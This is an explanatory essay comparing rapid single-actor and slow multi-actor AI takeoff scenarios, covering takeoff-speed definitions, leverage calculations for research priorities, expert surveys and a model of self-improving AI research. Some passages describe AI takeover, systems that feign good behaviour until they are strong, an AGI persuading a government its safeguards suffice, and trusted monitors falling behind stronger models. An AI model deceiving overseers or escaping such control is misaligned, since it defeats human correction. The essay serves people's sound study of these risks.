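# Rapid single-actor or slow multi-actor AI scenarios: which deserves more strategic attention

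## The two scenarios and the question between them

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have mostly worked with two scenarios for how people might lose control of it. In one, a single project builds a system that improves so fast that within months, or even days, nobody else can compete with it. In the other, AI improves over years in many companies and countries at once, and people gradually lose control as they compete with one another and hand more and more of their work to machines. The two scenarios call for partly different preparations, which compete for limited strategic attention: researchers' time, money from governments, companies and philanthropists, and the political effort needed to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. For example, someone who spends this year drafting an arms-control agreement for AI is not spending that time finding out whether a particular system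 deceives its makers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Timeline refers to the date AGI arrives, not how long takeoff lasts. For example, AGI could arrive in 2028 and take ten years to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2060 and take a week. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or humanity intend.

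Forecasters do not agree on what counts as AGI, and the disagreement matters more than one might expect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, set out eight definitions in use. They also separate three moments that people often run together: when a capability first exists inside some company, when it spreads into ordinary products and work, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. The gaps can be long. American factories waited two to four decades after first adopting electricity for the productivity gains to show up across the sector. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. (Software spreads faster than electric motors, of course. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two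 months.)

The scenarios also differ in how power is distributed. A world is unipolar if it has one dominant power, and multipolar if it has several, none of which can dictate to the rest. These powers might be companies, states or AI systems, and whether a world is unipolar can depend on which kind you count. For example, a united humanity could face several rival AI systems, or a divided humanity could face a single AI system.

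The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the extreme unipolar case a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The term covers much more than an AI takeover. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because it is in their interest and others will enforce it. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave alone. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it, whereas when one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it or take in the people who flee.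 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. A single superintelligent machine would be the quickest route, but Bostrom also describes slow ones, through treaties and growing public support.

### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

A faster takeoff gives people fewer chances to correct mistakes. Today, when users trick a language model into giving out dangerous information, its developer can patch the hole in the next version. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* contrasts this with a very fast takeoff, in which developers might have to find all such holes beforehand because there may be no next version that they can still safely modify. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would also have to settle large questions, such as what rights digital beings should have, without time for long deliberation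 or trial and error.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The scale is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell when AI has passed either end point. For example, a system can beat the best mathematicians at proving theorems and still fail at routine office tasks.

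*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoided this problem by defining takeoff in terms of economic growth instead of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives without a four-year doubling before it. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. World output now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The test therefore depends on whether people live through a few years of visibly extraordinary growth before growth becomes unmanageable.

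Christiano's scale, unlike Bostrom's, can be tested against past growth. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of world output, most of them from the economist Bradford DeLong, for any doubling in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years or fewer. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or fewer, though records from that time are very sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be close to unprecedented in recorded history. This is some reason to doubt it, but only some, because there have been few accelerations to learn from.

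Daniel Kokotajlo, the historical check's corresponding author, nevertheless thinks planners need to watch for the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk, rather than economic output. More capable AI would cause both economic growth and the loss of control, but not necessarily at the same time. Kokotajlo imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. Hardly any business could afford it, so it would barely affect the economy, yet it might be clever enough to persuade a government that the safeguards on it were adequate. Similarly, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, while world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not really pick up until about 1850. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, holds an extreme form of the same idea, in which economic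 growth stays near 5 percent a year until everybody dies.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, there have been smaller failures to learn from, the leading systems are varied rather than copies of one model, many people are alarmed, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. Kokotajlo grants that this definition is less precise, and nobody could settle a bet with it. But the argument against using output as an alarm seems right, because an alarm that may go off after control is gone is not much use. The argument is a weaker objection to Christiano's use of the test, which was to pin down what two camps of forecasters disagreed about.

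Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of takeoff in 2023, takes a middle way. He measures takeoff from the time AI can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to the time it can do all of them. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model put this at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The same takeoff looks longer when measured from the time AI automates 20 percent of AI research, because AI will probably automate much of that research before it automates 20 percent of the whole economy.

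Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, little happens at first while the software improves itself, and then centuries of invention arrive within months or less. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect AGI soon but no takeoff at all, perhaps an extra half a percentage point of growth. That would explain how two people can agree on the timeline and disagree completely about the danger. Unlike the other measures, this one also gives an idea of how much power a lead in AI confers. If a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader can probably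 impose its will on everyone else.

### Why "slow" is still fast

Everyone in this debate who forecasts a slow takeoff still expects change that is fast by ordinary standards. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In the version Cotra describes, AI has to automate factories and chip-making as well as software before the feedback becomes strong, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years.

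The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses some arithmetic to show that a takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still leave little time to act. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100. AI output then runs 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years, and the total runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Over the four years before it, the total grows from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet in three years AI has gone from producing about a tenth of what humans produce to producing three times as much. A government that waited for the growth figures to look odd would have had perhaps two years to act.

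The term "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that people hear it and conclude that AGI is far off, when many who expect a slow takeoff expect powerful AI sooner. The post suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but smoothness is also different from speed. A takeoff is continuous if capability follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it jumps. Slow progress can still contain surprises, and a capability that doubles in a month, then in a week, then in a day may follow a smooth curve. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski down safely.

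People who expect a takeoff now mostly disagree about whether it will take months or years. For the purpose of dividing attention, a rapid takeoff is one that lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or longer. A five-year takeoff is therefore slow, though Bostrom would have called it "moderate".

### From one dominant system to many, and back to speed

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued at length over whether one AI project could race ahead of the whole world when Bostrom's 2014 book gave the idea its fullest statement. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as a fraction:

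rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argued that once AI reaches human level, money and talent will pour in and optimization power will rise. It will rise faster still after the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. If recalcitrance stays level or falls, the result is a fast or moderate takeoff, which Bostrom thought likely without ruling out a slow one. The book's next chapter discussed "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, reconstructs the argument in ten steps, but its author admits to not believing it. The author questions whether any one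 project could come to supply most of its own inputs, which ordinary firms and research programmes do not.

Around 2018 the gradual view gained ground, largely through Christiano. He argued that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a somewhat worse AGI first, and that AGI would already change the world almost as much. He conceded that nuclear weapons are the great exception to this pattern. People who expected a fast takeoff were planning for a world much like the present one, in which somebody is suddenly about to gain a decisive advantage, while Christiano was planning for a world that weaker AI had already transformed. The debate was never settled, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

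The shift left some people unsure what to work on. In August 2021, JP Addison posted *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. Addison had believed for years in a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar world", which came with a fairly concrete list of things to do. Now at least half persuaded of the slow, multipolar alternative, Addison had much less idea what to do about it and asked the forum's readers.

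By 2026, worry about speed had returned and spread well beyond internet forums. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and argues from preliminary evidence that one is possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. Axios reported the warning on September 28 in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). A day earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam had published a sceptical reply to the same idea, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The blogger who introduced Naam's essay described belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs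 and safety people.

In 2026, the idea of rapid progress returned more strongly than the idea of a single leading actor. Chan and colleagues fear that one state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but they also allow that capabilities may spread to others quickly enough to preserve some checks on power. Earlier writers tended to treat the two ideas as one. Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with continuous acceleration spread among many. Kokotajlo includes the number of leading projects in the definition of a slow takeoff, and Addison links the two ideas with the word "therefore."

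Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely to end with many powers because commercial developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. This is a reason to associate slow progress with many actors, but there can be exceptions. Several companies a few weeks apart could go through an intelligence explosion together, or one state could build an unassailable position over ten years. The two scenarios combine speed and the number of actors, which are separate variables, so evidence that AI progress is about to accelerate does not by itself show that one actor will end up on top.

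## What makes a scenario deserve more attention

Suppose a foundation can pay for one more year of somebody's work, and has to choose between preparing for a rapid takeoff with one winner and preparing for a slow one with many. It would obviously want to know which scenario is more likely. But it would also want to know how much people stand to lose in each, and how much difference one more year of work would make. The value of an extra unit of work is these quantities multiplied together:

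value of one more unit = probability × stakes × leverage

Leverage is how much a unit of attention improves the outcome if the scenario occurs. Because leverage is multiplied by the scenario's probability, the more likely scenario does not always deserve more attention. For example, a town that expects ten house fires for every flood may still do better to spend its next dollar on a flood wall if it has a good fire brigade and no wall.

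### A worked example

Give the rapid case a probability of 0.3 and the slow case 0.7, with equal stakes. Suppose other people will do 10 units of useful work on the rapid case before it arrives, and 100 units on the slow case, which leaves more time for more people to join in. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the total work brings the same improvement. Going from 10 units to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra unit is worth about 1/10 in the rapid case and 1/100 in the slow one. Multiplying by the probabilities gives:

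rapid case: 0.3 × 1/10 = 0.030

slow case: 0.7 × 1/100 = 0.007

The next unit of work does about four times as much good in the scenario that probably won't happen. (Strictly, 1/10 and 1/100 are the slopes of the curve at those points. A whole extra unit is worth 0.029 and 0.007, which changes nothing.)

The next unit of work should go to the rapid case because it has only 10 of the 110 units so far, but the slow case should end up with most of the total. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the best division of everybody's work is in proportion to probability, or 3 to 7 in this example. The advantage of adding work to the rapid case shrinks as people do so, and disappears once that case has about 43 units. Two people who agree on all of this can still seem to disagree about which scenario "deserves more attention" if one means the total and the other means the next unit.

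Now suppose that in four out of five rapid takeoffs, events are so fast or unexpected that no preparation has any effect. That cuts the expected benefit of rapid-case work to a fifth, so an extra unit is worth 0.3 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.006, slightly less than the 0.007 for the slow case. Slow-case work is worth more whenever the chance that early work matters at all in a rapid takeoff is below about 23 percent.

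That discount is easy to misapply. Suppose instead that early work can always help, but four out of five projects, including other people's, are useless. Then other people have done only 2 useful units of work, not 10, and a new unit adds a fifth of a useful one. A fifth divided by 2 is 1/10, the same as before. The possibility that the whole effort is futile is therefore a much stronger objection to rapid-case work than a high failure rate among individual projects.

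### How quickly returns diminish

The example depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defends this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the idea to whole fields of research. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of work as problems that take 100 to 1,000, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Each tenfold increase in effort then solves about the same number of problems and produces roughly the same benefit.

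The logarithmic rule is approximate, and it can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Cotton-Barratt tried it in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of another unit fell by a factor of about 4, while the rule predicts 5. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of 1.4, while the rule predicts 2.

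If returns diminish more slowly than the rule implies, a neglected scenario has less of an advantage. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* mentions a gentler curve that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used in 2021 to model spending by the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, ten times as much work reduces the value of another unit by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 10. In the worked example, this modest change in the curve's shape removes the rapid case's whole advantage, cutting it from 4.3 to about 1.0, a tie. However, GiveWell mostly funds global health, and there is no particular reason to think AI safety research behaves the same way. Open Philanthropy's own default for grantmaking was logarithmic.

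Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper also applied a test of this kind to AI arriving within two decades and AI arriving in the five decades after that, using estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that late arrival would receive 10 times as much work in total. By these guesses, an extra unit of work on early arrival is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as one on late arrival.

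A rival model in the same paper reversed the answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that somebody who makes a field 1 percent larger today leaves it 1 percent larger for good. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, not on how much they will do later. The median guess was that they had done three times as much on late arrival, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. Individual estimates of how much more work late arrival would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. The safest conclusion seems to be that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good project for one is often better than an ordinary project for the other.

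### Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument

Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this reasoning to the speed of takeoff, and gave safety researchers and strategists different advice.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument starts from how much safety work people will do. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have some time to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread well beyond specialists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord could imagine public support at least as great as that for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. A takeoff that lasts weeks leaves no time for any of this. Because people will do far less safety work in total if takeoff is rapid, and returns diminish, an extra piece of research today matters most in that case. Safety researchers should therefore generally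 assume a rapid takeoff, even if they think a slow one is more likely.

The advice to strategists also assumes that people can affect how fast the takeoff is. If slow takeoffs go better because people do more safety work in them, then making a slow takeoff more likely is valuable. A strategist who takes a rapid takeoff as given will never consider doing so.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the difference with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the workings of the brain. Such a system would probably be hard to understand and control, so someone who assumes a rapid takeoff should oppose building it. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a rapid takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might even be a reason to prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worried that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage people to build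 it.

The value of changing the odds is easy to write down:

gain = probability shifted × (value of the slow case − value of the rapid case)

In the worked example, the slow case's 100 units of work are worth ln 100, or 4.6, and the rapid case's 10 units are worth ln 10, or 2.3. If the two cases would go equally well with equal amounts of work, the slow case is better by 2.3, and moving one percentage point of probability from rapid to slow is worth 0.01 × 2.3 = 0.023. That is slightly less than the value of one unit of rapid-case research (0.030) and more than that of three units of slow-case research (0.007 each). Nobody knows how much effort it takes to move the odds by a point, so this calculation can't show whether a given foundation should fund research or lobbying.

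The result changes if early work is futile in four out of five rapid takeoffs. The value of the rapid case then falls to about 0.5. Moving a point of probability away from that case is worth 0.041, while a unit of research on it is worth 0.006. Pessimism about early research is therefore a reason both to do less of it and to try harder to prevent a rapid takeoff.

The calculation assumes that the slow case is better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a world with many powers would be good overall, though they saw some advantages. It would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power for a while, and it would be less exposed to the failure of any one system, including one that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. If slow change has serious dangers of its own, the difference in value shrinks and could even become negative.

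### How well the premises hold up

The argument depends mostly on the premise that people will do much more work in a slow takeoff, but it doesn't require hundreds of times more. In the worked example, the rapid case deserves more attention as long as the slow case receives more than about 2.3 times as much useful work. That threshold seems fairly low for a process that lasts years instead of months.

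Even that is open to doubt, because the work has to be useful. A slow takeoff could create thousands of AI safety jobs that mostly involve preventing embarrassing product behavior. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. The same competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Extra years don't remove these incentives. In a 2026 survey of US national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, one respondent warned that safety would probably "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*). That is a single opinion, and much may depend on whether harmful incidents frighten people into acting. But Cotton-Barratt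 and Ord's comparison with climate change is not entirely reassuring, since decades of public concern have not stopped emissions.

Another premise is that work done now can help in a rapid takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves warned that research done before anyone knows what form AI will take may prove useless. That risk is smaller now. According to a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, if transformative AI comes soon, people can probably already name the countries and companies that will build it, the general techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in charge. Researchers can also experiment on systems that may be direct predecessors of the dangerous ones.

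On the other hand, some of the most promising methods for preventing an AI takeover work worse when progress is fast. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill note in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that the most practical methods use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them. If capability rises quickly, the trusted models soon fall far behind the models they monitor.

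A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay raised a related doubt. Safety work may achieve little at first, then a great deal, then little again, in which case extra work helps most in the middle. If alignment needs about 100 units of work, going from 10 to 11 accomplishes almost nothing, and the neglected rapid case is the wrong place to help. The reply was that nobody has a robust argument about how hard alignment is, so people should spread their guesses over a wide range, and the correction for this effect should then be modest. This is a good reply to someone who only suspects that the problem is hard, but it is weaker if there is a definite reason a small effort must fail, for example if the work consists of ten steps that each take a year and must happen in order.

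The argument also wrongly treats work on each case as useless in the other. People who favour preparing for early AI often add that this work carries over better than work done for later AI. Multiplier's reason is that researchers preparing for a later date have to guess at a situation that may be quite different from today's, whereas those preparing for an early date can start from what exists. Taylor and MacAskill agree that work aimed at early AI builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. But they also point out that some projects for later AI have to start now. For example, building a community of AI safety researchers in China will probably take many years.

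Even if early-AI work carries over better, that doesn't automatically favour rapid-case projects. Suppose half of each unit of work also counts in the other case. The value of a rapid-case project rises only from 0.030 to 0.0335, because the slow case already has plenty of work. The value of a slow-case project rises from 0.007 to 0.022, because the rapid case has only 10 units of work and an extra half unit adds a lot. So a slow-case project that also helps somewhat in a rapid takeoff may get most of its value from the rapid case.

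The carry-over argument, like Cotton-Barratt's paper, is about when AI arrives, not how fast takeoff is after that. A project that starts from today's language models may carry over well from a 2028 arrival to a 2035 one and still be useless in a takeoff that lasts a week.

### Estimates based on arrival dates

The most detailed recent attempts to quantify leverage also compare arrival dates. Multiplier starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which places 15 percent of their importance before 2029, 25 percent from 2029 to 2032, 20 percent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 percent later. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem and their efforts can be better targeted, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100, the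 shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent, so the years after 2036 go from the largest share to the smallest.

The adjustment for leverage is large enough to change a career decision. In the post's example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective in policy work. The degree is worth it on Greenblatt's forecast alone, but not after the adjustment, because the student would be in class during the years that matter most. The post says its multipliers may be "totally wrong", and they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

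Taylor and MacAskill, writing in January 2026, think arguments like this leave something out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows, and that future may be worth more on some timelines than on others. They separate two kinds of work:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of improving the future = improvement × probability of no takeover

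They then estimate the value of the future without a takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To simplify, they assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, which requires several things to go right. People must avoid extreme concentration of power, where fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources, and catastrophes such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Enough of the people in charge must also have values that would lead somewhere good on reflection. People must then do that reflecting without locking in a mistake, and trade and compromise with one another. Each estimate in the table assumes success in the rows above it, and the last row is the product of the others.

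| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
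| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from about 1.9 times to about 1.75, and doesn't change the order.)

MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor, mostly because he thinks good enough values are rare. But leverage depends on the ratio between the future's value on different timelines, and their ratios are fairly close. The future is worth about 1.3 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines by Taylor's figures, and about 1.5 times by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

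Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that threshold, and should concentrate on early timelines. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. With more time, they can start organizations, train people and perhaps hire AI systems to do safety research. Their resources can also grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

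Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the long-run future, rather than to prevent takeover, plan for AI arriving at dates like 2045. Such work helps only if there is no takeover, and they think takeover is less likely if AI comes later.

The authors don't put much weight on the numbers. They call many of them guesses, and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the early future look best. Much of the pattern comes from their judgments that early AI makes extreme concentration of power more likely and that late AI gives China and other authoritarian states more influence. A reader who disagrees with either judgment would probably reach a different answer.

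Their estimates compare arrival dates, which bear only indirectly on the speed of takeoff. Taylor and MacAskill argue that the two are linked. They say the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software is probably both the fastest and the first that AI companies will automate, and that if each improvement is hard to make, AGI will take longer to arrive and the takeoff after it will be slower. But many forecasters expect early AGI and a slow takeoff.

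The link with the number of actors is even weaker. MacAskill puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90 percent on the 2027 timeline, 75 percent on the 2035 timeline and 60 percent on the 2045 timeline, so even on the latest timeline one power probably ends up dominant. Using 1.3 or 1.5 as the relative stakes of the slow multi-actor scenario would be a mistake. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the two scenarios themselves.

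### What researchers think is likely

Few surveys have asked directly how likely these scenarios are, and the closest is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2020, three researchers asked 135 prominent people in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. They published the 75 replies in 2021. In one scenario, which is close to the rapid single-actor case, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, people lose influence to many AI systems that seek power. In a third, they lose it to systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The remaining choices were war, deliberate misuse and "other".

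No scenario stood out in the median probabilities, which were between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". Respondents disagreed sharply, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more. Sixty-nine percent had become less worried about the single hostile system since entering the field. Because the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened, the probabilities combine how likely a scenario is with how dangerous it is, which covers most of the test apart from leverage. They don't justify giving the single-system scenario special attention, although researchers had studied it far more than the others. But respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

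Nobody seems to have repeated that question since. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that there was still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. This is some evidence that researchers worry about speed, but it doesn't show how many actors they expected to share the results.

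Survey figures can also be less useful than they look. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, reports that the average expert expected 23 percent of panel members to say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI by 2030. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23 percent probability of the scenario, and the institute reworded its report after a reader pointed this out. "Rapid" also referred to AI's progress by 2030, not to how long takeoff would last.

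In the largest recent comparison of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts put the probability at 18 percent for the concentration of power and 17 percent for competition between developers or states. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for competition fell to 7 percent, but the estimate for concentration of power fell only to 11 percent.

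Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the drops as evidence that work on competition has more leverage, and they did not ask the experts how tractable each risk was. The categories also do not match the two scenarios, since either danger can arise at either speed.

A smaller survey in February 2026 did ask 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, all attending a private summit, where extra effort should go. Forty-three wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. One critic objected that the organizers had invited mostly like-minded people and given them essays arguing for some of the same conclusions. Priorities differ outside such circles. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's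 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and existential threats were not the dominant concern.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", and adds that preparation may have to start well before the uncertainty is resolved. How much the disagreement matters depends on leverage. In the worked example, the rapid case deserves the next unit of work if its probability is above about 9 percent, so someone who puts it at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent should both choose the rapid case. If early work is futile in four out of five rapid takeoffs, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and only the second person should choose it.

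## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

The case for a rapid takeoff rests mostly on a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do some AI research, which produces better or cheaper systems that then do more of the research. If each cycle is quicker than the last, years of progress could fit into months. However, people at the leading companies still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

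Feedback can grow or die out. A microphone near a loudspeaker squeals only if the sound comes back louder than it went in. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the one before. People disagree about whether AI systems doing research will improve fast enough to make up for that.

### A model with fixed computing power

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. Progress then has to come from software, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers as before. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort, all the research done so far, doubles once. Then:

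length of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the last one

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the company now gets through research twice as fast. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work at twice the speed, so it lasts about 1.35 times as long. With r = 1.5, it takes only about 1.6 times as much work and lasts 0.79 times as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. If the first doubling takes three months, the next nine go like this:

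| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 43 months | 160 months |
| 1.0 | the same length | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 11 days | 13 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A company with r = 1.5 gets there in about 13 months, while one with r = 0.7 needs more than 13 years. (Taken literally, r = 1.5 also gives infinitely many doublings within 15 months, so the model must break down somewhere.)

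All of these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that takes one month instead of three, the 13 months shrink to a little over four, and even a company with r = 0.7 completes its first five doublings in about ten months. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but whether a takeoff lasts months or years also depends on how long the first doubling takes.

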